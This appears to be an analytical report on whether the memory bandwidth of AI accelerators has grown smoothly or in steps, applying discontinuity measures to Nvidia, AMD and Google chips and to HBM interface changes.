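# Has the memory bandwidth of AI chips grown smoothly or in generational steps?

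## What memory bandwidth is and why its pattern of growth matters

Memory bandwidth is the peak rate at which a chip can read data from its main memory or write data to it. Makers of AI chips quote it in gigabytes per second (GB/s) or, for recent products, terabytes per second (TB/s, or 1,000 GB/s). Nvidia, the dominant maker, was selling data-centre chips with 288 GB/s just before 2016, and its H100 of 2022 has 3,350 GB/s. It is less clear whether bandwidth rose steadily or in jumps as makers adopted new generations of memory. This matters to forecasters because some arguments that AI progress will be gradual rely on computing hardware improving steadily.

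### How a fast chip ends up idle

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once. The usual measure of its arithmetic speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication.

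Numbers have to reach a chip's arithmetic units before the chip can compute with them. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the times for arithmetic and data transfer separately. The arithmetic time is the number of operations divided by the chip's FLOP/s, and the transfer time is the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. A chip can usually do both at once, so the job takes about as long as the slower of the two.

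An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and load 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, which is about 295 operations for each byte loaded (own calculation: 989 ÷ 3.35). Any program that does fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle.

Whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a program depends on how often it reuses the data it has loaded. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes a neural network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs running on the older V100, which must do at least 139 operations per byte to reach its peak arithmetic speed. When the layer processes 512 examples together, the chip does 315 operations per byte, so arithmetic is the limit. With one example at a time, it does only one operation per byte, because it still has to load all the layer's weights (the learned numbers that make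 up the model) but uses each of them for only one example. The chip then runs at less than 1% of its peak arithmetic speed (own calculation: 1 ÷ 139).

Language models come close to the one-at-a-time case when they generate text, because they produce an answer one token (a word or part of one) after another. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that in this phase, called decoding, the chip loads the weights for one token and uses them once before the next step.

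### Where the memory sits

Chips use two main kinds of memory. SRAM is fast and sits inside the processor, but it takes far more chip area per byte than DRAM, so there is never much of it. DRAM is denser and slower, and it serves as the chip's main memory. Nvidia's A100 has 80 GB of DRAM but only 40 MB of shared on-chip SRAM cache. On Nvidia's V100, the shared cache delivers 3.1 TB/s, while main memory delivers about 0.9 TB/s. "Memory bandwidth" without qualification means the main-memory figure.

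DRAM can sit around the processor on the circuit board or beside it in the same package. Nvidia's M40 used the first layout, with 384 data wires joining the processor to separate memory chips. Its memory was GDDR, the kind used in graphics cards, which relies on relatively few wires, each running fast. The M40's successor, the P100 of 2016, put High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) in the same package as the processor. Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) describes four stacks of DRAM right beside the processor, each made of four dies (bare pieces of silicon) connected by tiny vertical wires. A thin sheet of silicon under the stacks and the processor carries 4,096 data wires between them, and the whole assembly fits in a package 55 millimetres square. Bandwidth rose from 288 GB/s on the M40 to 732 GB/s on the P100.

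The "generational steps" are the successive generations of HBM. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) dates HBM to 2013, HBM2 to 2016, HBM2E to 2019, HBM3 to 2022, HBM3E to 2023 and HBM4 to 2026.

Memory capacity is the amount of data that main memory can hold, in gigabytes. It determines whether a model fits on the chip, while bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read the data stored there. Capacity can fall even as bandwidth rises. From the M40 to the P100, maximum capacity fell by a third, from 24 GB to 16 GB, while bandwidth rose two and a half times. Reading the whole memory once took about 83 milliseconds on the 24 GB M40 and about 22 on the P100 (own calculation: capacity ÷ bandwidth).

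### Peak figures

All chip figures here are peak values from makers' datasheets, and real programs get less. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that AI training uses between 20% and 70% of peak arithmetic speed. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) argue for using peaks anyway because they are comparable across products and decades and let one look at each part of a chip separately. No single benchmark program exists for every chip since 2007.

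Peak bandwidth figures vary somewhat with test conditions and rounding. Nvidia advertised the P100 as having three times the bandwidth of the M40, although the datasheet figures give only 2.5 times (own calculation: 732 ÷ 288). Most of the difference comes from error correction, which reduces the bandwidth of the M40's GDDR5 memory but not of the P100's HBM2. According to a footnote in an Nvidia technical overview, the company compared the chips with error correction switched on. The same overview rounds the P100's bandwidth down to 720 GB/s. Differences of this size do not matter for a trend over twenty years, but they can matter when measuring a single step.

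### Growth rates and doubling times

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, one can describe its pace by that percentage or by its doubling time. For example, a chip series whose bandwidth starts at 100 GB/s and grows by 25% a year reaches 125 GB/s after one year, 156 after two and 195 after three, and passes 200 shortly afterwards. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. For 25% that is 0.693 ÷ 0.223, or about 3.1 years.

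Researchers usually estimate such a rate from real products by plotting the natural logarithm of bandwidth against release year and fitting a straight line. If the line has slope β, the annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β.

Published estimates agree that bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted this problem in 1995 and coined the term "memory wall" for it. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) restates their argument. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in fast on-chip memory and has to fetch the other 20% from DRAM. If fetching that 20% takes more than five clock cycles, DRAM alone limits the processor's speed, and faster arithmetic gains nothing. Arithmetic and DRAM speeds were both improving exponentially, but at different rates, so the gap between them was bound to grow exponentially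 too. Gholami and colleagues calculate that the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose about 60,000-fold over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth rose about 100-fold.

| Source | Hardware | Bandwidth growth per year | Bandwidth doubling time | Arithmetic growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | All Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 62.3% (16-bit) |
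| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Only the top Nvidia GPU of each year | 29.6% | 2.7 years | 68.7% (16-bit) |
| Epoch AI (2023) | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 18%* | 4.1 years | 35%* (32-bit) |
| Gholami and colleagues | Server hardware, about 20 years | 26%* | 2.9 years* | 73%* |
| Ma and Patterson | Nvidia GPUs, 2012–2022 | 33%* | 2.4 years* | 55%* (64-bit) |

*Own conversion from the multiples or doubling times in the source.

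The growth rates in the bandwidth column range from 18% to 33%, at least partly because they cover different chips and years. Bandwidth grows more slowly in a list that includes cheap cards than in a list of only the fastest ones. The arithmetic column also mixes number formats, and 16-bit speed has risen greatly because of special circuits that older chips lacked.

None of these rates shows whether growth was smooth. Fitting a line assumes a constant growth rate, but the individual products may have stayed close to the line or jumped from one side of it to the other.

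### What "not smooth" can mean

Makers release chips at intervals, so any chart of chip bandwidth rises in steps. If the underlying technology improves by exactly 25% a year and a maker launches a new product every two years, each product will beat the last by 56%. After a three-year gap, the rise is 95%. Nvidia's main data-centre designs came out in 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and such uneven gaps would produce steps of quite different sizes even on a steady trend. A "step" below means a rise of any size concentrated in one product launch, and finding one is not evidence of anything unusual. Steps may also be getting smaller, since the large makers, according to Patel and Singh, have now committed to roughly annual releases.

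A change in the growth rate can make a forecast less accurate every year without any single launch being a surprise. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted separate lines to Nvidia's HBM and GDDR products and found that bandwidth grew by 26.8% a year among the HBM products, about 14 percentage points faster than among the GDDR ones. At those rates, bandwidth doubles in under three years with HBM and in nearly six with GDDR (own calculation). The comparison probably overstates HBM's effect, because after 2016 Nvidia kept GDDR mainly for designs that it shared with desktop and workstation cards. The GDDR line is therefore a poor guide to how Nvidia's fastest chips would have developed without HBM.

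Another pattern is a jump in level, where one product lands far above the earlier trend. Growth may then continue at the old rate from the higher base. Identifying a jump requires a threshold for how far above trend counts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, reserves the word "discontinuity" for a step at least ten years ahead of trend. At 25% growth a year, ten years of progress is a factor of 9.3 (own calculation: 1.25^10).

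A single launch can continue a product series, start a faster line and bring a large jump in bandwidth. Nvidia's P100 was the next product in a series, but it also started the faster HBM line and had more than twice the bandwidth of the best GDDR product in Nvidia's previous design family. Separating these effects requires knowing the trend before the launch, the time since the last product and the growth that followed.

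### Why the pattern matters

AI Impacts began collecting historical jumps in progress to judge whether AI performance is likely to jump too (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends and counts ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress on the previous trend.

Other forecasters start from the inputs to AI. An influential report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, does this for AI takeoff (how quickly AI might improve as it nears and passes human level). Its central quantity is "effective compute", the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better software needs only a tenth as many operations for the same task, effective compute rises tenfold with no new chips. The report models how software research, hardware research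 and growing budgets would raise effective compute over time.

Physical computation is spending multiplied by the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys, which has grown fairly steadily. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated that operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. A newer Epoch AI estimate, published in August 2026 and based on the chips customers actually bought, is that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, or doubled every 1.7 years. If capabilities follow effective compute, and effective compute grows without sudden jumps, AI progress should be gradual too.

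The objection is that FLOP/s per dollar may be the wrong measure. If memory limits a model's speed, extra arithmetic capacity goes unused, and a steady trend in arithmetic is weak evidence about what the hardware can do for AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. That comparison does not isolate memory, but it shows that arithmetic capacity and the useful work chips deliver can grow at different rates.

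The objection holds only if bandwidth jumps by more than ordinary product launches would produce anyway. If bandwidth limits AI progress but grows slowly and evenly, it makes that progress slower but no more sudden.

Ma and Patterson place the memory limit in decoding, when a finished model generates output. Training processes many tokens at once, which allows plenty of reuse of data loaded from memory, and they class it with the work that arithmetic speed often limits. Bandwidth therefore most directly affects how fast and how cheaply finished models run, whereas forecasts of effective compute are based mostly on the arithmetic used to train them.

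## How steps are measured, and the launch record from 2007 to 2026

A doubling of bandwidth is ordinary if it comes three years after the last product, but surprising if it comes after three months. AI Impacts accounts for this by measuring jumps in years of progress.

### Converting a gain into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure the group was using in 2019. A researcher chooses a measure and collects the best value known at each date. For each new value, the researcher estimates the average growth rate up to the previous value, calculates how many years the new gain would have taken at that rate, and subtracts the years it actually took. In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years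 at the earlier rate but took five, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend. The group calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large".

Chip bandwidth grows by a percentage each year, so the calculation uses logarithms:

years ahead of trend = ln(new ÷ old) ÷ g − years elapsed

Here g is the yearly growth rate in logarithms. For growth of 25% a year, g is ln(1.25), or 0.223. Suppose a maker's best chip has 1,000 GB/s and bandwidth has been growing at that rate. Two years later, the maker launches a chip with 2,500 GB/s. The gain equals ln(2.5) ÷ g = 0.916 ÷ 0.223 = 4.1 years of progress, so the chip is 2.1 years ahead of trend. To be ten years ahead, it would need twelve years of progress, or about 14,600 GB/s. The trend value after two years is about 1,560 GB/s, so a ten-year discontinuity at this growth rate means a chip with about nine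 times the trend bandwidth.

Subtracting the elapsed years keeps the method from counting a catch-up after a delay as a breakthrough. If a measure doesn't improve for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, it scores zero.

Choosing the earlier trend is the hardest part of measuring a step. Researchers at AI Impacts pick the stretch of history they think best represents the current trend and take the average growth between its first and last points, rather than fitting a line through all the data. They score a point only if at least two earlier ones exist, and leave out points whose value is too ambiguous. They keep the old growth rate after a single jump and switch to a faster one only if a second jump follows.

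These choices can produce a high score even when the earlier points are few or scattered. The trend is then less reliable, so a new point far above it is not very surprising. AI Impacts therefore has a researcher judge whether each discontinuity clearly departs from an established trend, and calls those that pass "robust".

### Nvidia's flagships

The table shows the formula's results for Nvidia's flagship series, based on the company's published peak figures and the month it announced each part. The earlier growth rate is always measured from the C870 of 2007 to the last part that set a record. The table omits several parts Nvidia sold between the C870 and the K40, but this does not affect the scores because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last points. The last column gives each part's distance from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eleven bandwidths.

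| Part | Announced | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ratio to previous part | Years ahead of earlier trend | Years above (+) or below (−) fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | June 2007 | GDDR3 | 76.8 | – | – | +1.1 |
| K40 | Nov 2013 | GDDR5 | 288 | 3.75 | – | −0.7 |
| P100 | Apr 2016 | HBM2 | 732 | 2.54 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| V100 | May 2017 | HBM2 | 900 | 1.23 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| A100 40 GB | May 2020 | HBM2 | 1,555 | 1.73 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
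| A100 80 GB | Nov 2020 | HBM2E | 2,039 | 1.31 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| H100 | Mar 2022 | HBM3 | 3,350 | 1.64 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| H200 | Nov 2023 | HBM3E | 4,800 | 1.43 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| B200 | Mar 2024 | HBM3E | 8,000 | 1.67 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| B300 | Mar 2025 | HBM3E | 8,000 | 1.00 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Rubin | Jan 2026 | HBM4 | 19,200 | 2.40 | +1.3 | +2.0 |

*Ratios, scores and distances are own calculations. Rubin's score counts from the B200, because the B300 set no record.*

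The K40, P100 and Rubin have the largest ratios, but the K40 came more than six years after the C870. The P100 and Rubin both widened the interface between memory and processor. Every other launch multiplied bandwidth by 1.7 or less.

Even these two steps are modest when measured in years. The P100 brought about four and a half years of progress after a wait of nearly two and a half years. To count as a ten-year discontinuity, it would have needed about 3,700 GB/s, more than the H100 offered six years later (own calculation). The P100 would have reached that threshold only if the earlier trend had been slower than 8% a year, and the same is true of Rubin. Bandwidth actually grew by 23% a year from the C870 to the K40.

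Choosing another trend can give a very different answer. Nvidia's K20X of November 2012 had 250 GB/s, and the M40 of November 2015 had 288 GB/s, the same as the K40. Growth over those three years was less than 5% a year, and using that as the trend in the formula would put the P100 about 19 years ahead (own calculation). That would be a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, but hardly a robust one, because three slow years are a weak basis for a trend when growth had been much faster in the previous five. The period also looks slow only if one counts single processors, since in late 2014 Nvidia launched the K80, a board with two processors and a combined 480 GB/s. Keeping the long trend but counting from the M40 gives a score of 5.5.

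### Refreshes and revised figures

Makers often put newer memory on an existing processor design, which splits one large step into two smaller ones. The H200 is an H100 with faster and larger memory. Without the H200, bandwidth would have risen from 3,350 to 8,000 GB/s in a single launch, a ratio of 2.4 that matches Rubin's, instead of in two steps with ratios of 1.43 and 1.67. Bandwidth similarly rose to 2.3 times the V100's in two steps, first with the original A100 and then with its 80 GB version. A list that includes only the first product of each design therefore shows fewer, larger steps than one that includes these refreshes, even though the chips available to buyers were the same.

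A refresh sometimes raises the next chip's score instead of lowering it. The B200 came only four months after the H200, so almost all of its gain counts as ahead of trend. Comparing the B200 with the H100 instead gives a larger ratio but lowers its score from 1.7 to 1.4 years, because the wait was two years. The B300 has more memory than the B200 but no more bandwidth. Measuring Rubin's wait from the B300 would raise its score from 1.3 to 2.5 years, even though Rubin would be no faster. Measuring from the last chip that set a bandwidth record avoids this increase.

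Rubin's figure has also changed several times. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026), Nvidia originally specified 13 TB/s and had raised this to 22.2 TB/s by January 2026 to stay ahead of AMD's competing MI455X. Nvidia's preliminary datasheet of June 2026 still listed up to 22 TB/s. Amir's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reported that the company had lowered the figure by the end of October. Nvidia's current specification is 19.2 TB/s.

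These revisions to Rubin's bandwidth affect the score more than most methodological choices do. Rubin would be 1.8 years ahead of trend at 22 TB/s, but almost exactly on trend at the original 13 TB/s (own calculations). The 2026 step therefore comes partly from a late decision to run the new memory faster than first planned.

The size of the step also depends on which Rubin system a customer buys. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that Nvidia cut the official total bandwidth of the eight-processor server from 176 to 130 TB/s, a deeper cut than the one for the 72-processor rack. The server's new total is about 16 TB/s per processor, or twice the B200's bandwidth, while the rack's 19.2 TB/s, shown in the table, is 2.4 times the B200's (own calculations).

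The B200 has a smaller ambiguity of the same kind. Del Sozzo and colleagues extrapolated the features of the B200 and B300 from eight-processor servers, and the highest bandwidth in their data is 7,700 GB/s. Using 7,700 instead of 8,000 GB/s for the B200 changes its score and Rubin's by less than 0.2 years.

Announcement dates are easy to establish, but they come before the chips are in use. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) reports that when Nvidia launched Rubin at a trade show in January 2026, the chips had come back from the factory, but the company was still getting systems running in its own laboratories. Nvidia has since reported racks running at cloud companies including CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The scores are comparable only if every chip is given the same kind of date. Moving Rubin to November 2026 while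 leaving the B200 at its announcement would cut Rubin's score to about half a year.

### AMD and Google as a check

Other chipmakers may not have followed Nvidia's timing. The next table compares several AMD and Google accelerators with the line fitted to Nvidia's parts, again using the makers' published peak bandwidths.

| Part | Announced | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Ratio to maker's previous part listed | Years above (+) or below (−) Nvidia's line |
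|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI100 | Nov 2020 | 1,229 | – | −2.5 |
| AMD MI250X | Nov 2021 | 3,277 | 2.67 | −0.1 |
| AMD MI300X | Dec 2023 | 5,300 | 1.62 | −0.4 |
| AMD MI355X | June 2025 | 8,000 | 1.51 | −0.5 |
| Google TPU v3 | May 2018 | 900 | – | −1.1 |
| Google TPU v4 | May 2021 | 1,200 | 1.33 | −3.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | Dec 2023 | 2,765 | 2.30 | −2.8 |
| Google Ironwood | Apr 2025 | 7,370 | 2.67 | −0.6 |

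*Ratios and distances are own calculations.*

AMD and Google have each made steps at least as large as Nvidia's, but in different years. AMD's came in 2021, when it put two processor dies in one package, and Google's largest came in 2025, while Nvidia's came in 2016 and 2026. None of AMD's or Google's chips is above Nvidia's line, so these steps mostly brought a maker that had fallen behind back to about Nvidia's level. The highest bandwidth available from any of the three makers therefore rose more evenly than the bandwidth of AMD's or Google's own chips.

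Scores based on these shorter records depend heavily on a few chips. If AMD's trend starts with the MI25 of 2017, which had 484 GB/s, the MI250X is 2.6 years ahead. If it starts with the MI60 of 2018, which had 1,024 GB/s, the MI250X is 9.8 years ahead, just short of a discontinuity. Google's TPU v5p is about six years ahead of a trend drawn through only two earlier chips (own calculations).

### Lines fitted to many chips

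A fitted line uses all the products, so it depends less on any single starting point. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT produced the most thorough fit for Nvidia, using 102 data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They took the figures from Nvidia's documents where possible and from online databases otherwise. Across all 102 GPUs, bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted a line to 18 top GPUs, at most one for each year, and found that bandwidth grew by 29.6% a year. They chose the GPUs by average arithmetic speed at three levels of precision and required a published launch price, so bandwidth played no role in the selection. They counted a board with several processors as one GPU. Bandwidth in this list ranges from the C870's 76.8 GB/s to 7,700 GB/s. The eleven flagships above give a similar rate of 31% a year without Rubin, which launched after the MIT data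 end, and 33% with it (own calculations).

Epoch AI's 2023 fit is slower, with bandwidth doubling about every four years, within a range of three to five. The two studies are partly consistent, since the MIT figure for all GPUs lies within that range, though its figure for the top GPUs, 2.68 years, is below it.

The main reason for the difference is the choice of chips. Epoch AI included accelerators that researchers had commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments, regardless of maker or market. Its data include consumer graphics cards such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4070, which has 504 GB/s, less than a sixth of the H100's bandwidth. Recent consumer cards lower the recent end of the trend line and make growth look slower. Del Sozzo and colleagues likewise attribute their higher growth rates for arithmetic to Epoch AI's varied list, which gives weight to devices that few AI developers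 use.

The earlier end date of Epoch AI's study matters less. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's flagships grew by 29% a year from the C870 to the H100, the fastest chip in the study, and by 32% a year from the C870 to the B200 (own calculations). Epoch AI has since expanded its collection to over 180 accelerators, including chips clearly built for machine learning that have no documented use in training a notable model.

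A mixed list of chips is better for estimating what hardware a typical researcher had, even if it shows slower growth. A forecast of what the leading laboratories can buy should use the top chips.

### Why a good fit can hide a step

The line through the 18 top parts has an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. This is weaker evidence of smooth growth than it seems, because bandwidth in this list rose a hundredfold over the period. Against that much growth, a product with twice its expected bandwidth adds very little to the total variation.

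R² can stay high even when a trend contains a large jump. In an artificial example, 18 products launch a year apart and bandwidth grows at a constant rate, except that the tenth product brings four extra years of progress. A straight line through the logarithms of bandwidth has an R² of 0.98, the same as the MIT fit. If the tenth product brings ten extra years instead, enough to meet AI Impacts' threshold, R² falls only to 0.94 (own calculations), and most readers would still take that for a smooth trend.

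A low R² does not show that progress was jerky either. For all 102 GPUs in the MIT study, R² is only 0.73, but much of the scatter comes from Nvidia selling cheap and expensive cards at the same time. For example, the A2 of 2021 has 200 GB/s, about a tenth of what the A100 offered a year earlier.

Distance from the line, measured in years, is easier to interpret. It is the difference between the logarithms of a part's actual and predicted bandwidth, divided by the slope of the line. A distance of +2 means the part arrived two years earlier than the line predicts. Unlike R², this number does not improve just because the record gets longer. Assuming one part a year over the period, the MIT fit's R² of 0.98 corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.8 years (own calculation).

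Among Nvidia's flagships in the first table, Rubin is farthest from the trend line, at two years ahead, and seven of the eleven parts lie within nine months of it. These launch-day distances leave out what happened between launches. Just before the P100 launched, Nvidia's best single processor still had the K40's 288 GB/s and was about three years behind the line. The P100 moved Nvidia slightly above it. Rubin took Nvidia from about one year behind to two years ahead (own calculations). Bandwidth has therefore grown in steps, the largest equal to roughly three years of trend growth, and has never been much more than three years from the trend.

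The fitted line includes chips released after the one being measured. The P100 looks unremarkable partly because its successors stayed on the higher path. AI Impacts' score is closer to measuring how surprised a forecaster would have been in March 2016, without knowing that later chips would stay on that path. The two measures agree on the order of magnitude. Against the long trend, both put every Nvidia flagship less than three years ahead.

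### Whether growth sped up in 2016

The switch to stacked memory could have raised the growth rate as well as the level. R² can't show whether it did, because it would stay above 0.99 even if growth rose from 23% to 31% a year halfway through the period (own calculation). Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth about 14 percentage points faster among HBM parts than among GDDR parts, but most of the later GDDR parts are lower-tier cards, which may explain some of the gap.

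The fastest GDDR card in the MIT data has 1,597 GB/s, barely more than the A100 of 2020. Before 2016, the flagships used GDDR, and their bandwidth grew by 23% a year from the C870 to the K40. The GDDR line as a whole grew by only about 13% a year, which suggests that the later, cheaper cards account for much of its slow growth. The bandwidth of the HBM parts grew by 26.8% a year, slightly more slowly than the 29.6% of the top series, which includes the GDDR years.

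It is better to compare only the flagships. Their bandwidth grew by 29% a year from the C870 to the P100, and by 28% a year over the next seven and a half years, from the P100 to the H200 (own calculations). The first figure includes the jump to the P100 itself. Without that jump, the earlier rate is 23% a year, measured up to the K40. Stacked memory may therefore have raised the growth rate by a few percentage points, but the data fit a single jump in bandwidth, with no lasting change in the growth rate, about as well.

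If growth has sped up, the change looks more recent. All five parts from the V100 to the H200 are below the fitted line, while the B200 and Rubin are above it. Bandwidth quadrupled in the just over two years between the H200's announcement and Rubin's, much faster than anything earlier in the series. But that faster growth is based on only two launches, and Rubin's specification was cut ten months after Nvidia announced it.

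## Interface width: stacked memory in 2016 and the doubling with HBM4 in 2026

Nvidia's P100 and Rubin each more than doubled the bandwidth of the company's previous best chip within about two and a half years, and both came with a large increase in the number of wires between processor and memory. Each wire carries a certain number of bits per second, so a chip's peak bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each. For stacked memory this gives:

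bandwidth (GB/s) = number of stacks × width per stack (bits) × pin speed (Gbps) ÷ 8

The first two terms multiplied together give the interface width, and dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Rubin has eight stacks with 2,048 data wires each, running at 9.375 Gbps per wire, so its bandwidth is 8 × 2,048 × 9.375 ÷ 8 = 19,200 GB/s. GDDR chips don't come in stacks, so their interface width is the total number of data wires. The K40 had 384 wires running at 6 Gbps each, which gives 288 GB/s.

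Makers often publish a chip's bandwidth without its pin speed, but the same formula gives the pin speed if the interface width is known. The pin speeds, ratios and scores below were calculated for this report unless the text names a source.

### Why width changes rarely

Before 2016, Nvidia raised bandwidth mainly by making the data wires faster. The C870 of 2007 and the K40 of 2013 both had 384 wires, so the 3.75-fold gain in bandwidth between them came entirely from raising the speed of each wire from 1.6 to 6 Gbps. Adding many more wires would have been awkward because a GDDR5 chip has only 32, so an interface of 4,096 wires would have needed 128 memory chips around a single processor.

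HBM gets around this by giving each memory device far more wires. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that a single stack of HBM3E has over a thousand wires to the processor beside it, plus more for power and control. Neither a circuit board nor the ordinary base layer of a chip package can fit so many wires so close together. Makers therefore run them through an interposer, a thin sheet under the processor and the stacks, because a factory can print much finer wires on it than on a circuit board. Adopting this kind of packaging raises the limit from hundreds of data wires to thousands.

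Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the stack. To make them, manufacturers etch holes through every memory die except the top one and fill the holes with metal. They then grind each die down until the metal shows on the far side, and bond the dies together on top of a base die that connects the stack to the interposer. The wires take up space that could have held data. According to Patel and colleagues, HBM3 from the Korean memory maker SK Hynix stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while one of the company's ordinary DDR4 chips stores 0.296.

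Stacks also have to sit right against the processor's edge. According to Patel and colleagues, only two of the four edges are available, because the other two handle connections to the rest of the system. A designer who wants more wires can add another stack if there is room. Otherwise the only option is more wires per stack, which no designer can decide alone.

JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, sets the number of wires per stack. Its members include companies that make memory and companies that buy it, and they all have to design to the same layout. The HBM2 standard, which TechPowerUp reproduced, specifies 1,024 data wires per stack and up to 256 GB/s. A later revision, also on TechPowerUp, allowed up to 307 GB/s with the same 1,024 wires, so the permitted pin speed had risen from 2 to 2.4 Gbps. HBM3 divided the wires into more independent channels but still had 1,024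 of them.

This is why pin speed can rise gradually while width stays fixed for a decade. Processors need only modest changes to use a memory stack that runs 20% faster, but a stack with 20% more wires would not fit any processor on the market. The HBM4 standard of April 2025 was the first to change the width, and a Samsung executive quoted in JEDEC's announcement said the standardisation work took three years. Barry Wagner, who chairs the committee responsible, is a marketing director at Nvidia, so the biggest buyer of HBM has some say in when the width changes.

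### The 2016 change: many more wires, each much slower

The P100 had four memory stacks and therefore 4,096 data wires, 10.7 times as many as the K40. Its total bandwidth was 732 GB/s, or 1.43 Gbps per wire, while the K40's wires were 4.2 times as fast. Total bandwidth was thus about 2.5 times the K40's (10.7 ÷ 4.2).

HBM runs its wires slowly mainly to save energy. Sending a bit usually means charging or discharging a wire, and the energy this takes rises with the length of the wire and with the square of the voltage. A GDDR wire crosses several centimetres of circuit board. To send 6 Gbps through it, the chips at both ends need strong drivers and extra circuitry to keep the signal clean, which use more power. An HBM wire is only a few millimetres long, and at a low speed much simpler circuits are enough. Patel and colleagues give lower energy use as one of the reasons for putting HBM right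 beside the processor. They call HBM's signalling speeds "mediocre", but the width of the interface makes up for them.

The HBM4 standard allows memory makers to choose a supply voltage between 0.7 and 0.9 volts for the data wires. On the same wire, the lowest setting would use about 40% less energy per bit than the highest, because the energy scales with the square of the voltage and (0.7 ÷ 0.9)² is 0.60.

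Energy doesn't explain all of the slowdown, though. The HBM2 standard allowed 2 Gbps per wire, and the P100 ran at about 70% of that. The first HBM2 stacks probably could not reach full speed in large enough numbers. A year later, the V100 ran the same number of wires, 4,096, at 1.76 Gbps, so some of the benefit of the wider interface arrived with the next product. At 2 Gbps, the P100 would have had 1,024 GB/s and been 3.7 years ahead of the earlier trend instead of 2.1.

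In a more extreme case, each of the P100's 4,096 wires would have run as fast as the K40's. Its bandwidth would then have been 3,072 GB/s, nearly as much as that of the H100 in 2022, and 9.1 years ahead of trend. So even with no loss of speed, the wider interface would have fallen just short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

The 2016 jump looks far more discontinuous when measured by the number of wires alone. That number was the same in 2013 as in 2007, so at its past growth rate of zero it would never have reached 4,096. A component that stays constant for years and then jumps will always look highly discontinuous by a method based on past growth. But wires matter for the bandwidth they provide, and the same decision that multiplied their number also made each one slower, so bandwidth is the relevant measure for forecasting AI.

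Nvidia's Titan X graphics card, announced in July 2016, gives an estimate of what the company would have offered that year without HBM. It used an improved kind of GDDR5. The card had 384 wires, like the K40, but they ran at 10 Gbps each and gave it 480 GB/s. On the earlier trend, the flagship would have reached that bandwidth within a few months of the same date. The older technology was therefore still keeping up with the trend, and HBM provided about 50% more bandwidth than it could.

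GDDR has kept improving since then, but its gap with HBM has become very large. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia planned the Rubin CPX as a cheaper companion to Rubin, with 512 wires of GDDR7. At a likely 32 Gbps per wire, it would have about 2 TB/s. Nvidia's figure for Rubin itself at the time was 20.5 TB/s, from 32 times as many wires running at less than a third of the speed. GDDR7 is attractive because it costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, according to SemiAnalysis.

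### Choosing the P100's predecessor

The P100's score depends on which earlier chip one compares it with. In the table, the earlier trend always runs from the C870 to that chip.

| Predecessor | Announced | Bandwidth (GB/s) | P100's ratio to it | P100's years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 | Nov 2013 | 288 | 2.54 | +2.1 |
| K80 (board with two processors) | Nov 2014 | 480 | 1.53 | +0.3 |
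| AMD Fury X | June 2015 | 512 | 1.43 | +0.7 |
| M40 | Nov 2015 | 288 | 2.54 | +5.5 |

The K40 is the natural starting point for measuring the P100's gain, because the M40 only matched the K40's record. Counting from the M40 credits the P100 with the two years of growth missing between the K40 and the M40. There is still a case for the M40, since a customer who always bought the newest data-centre chip would have gone from an M40 to a P100 in five months. None of these scores reaches ten years, whereas the short trend that starts in 2012 gives 19.

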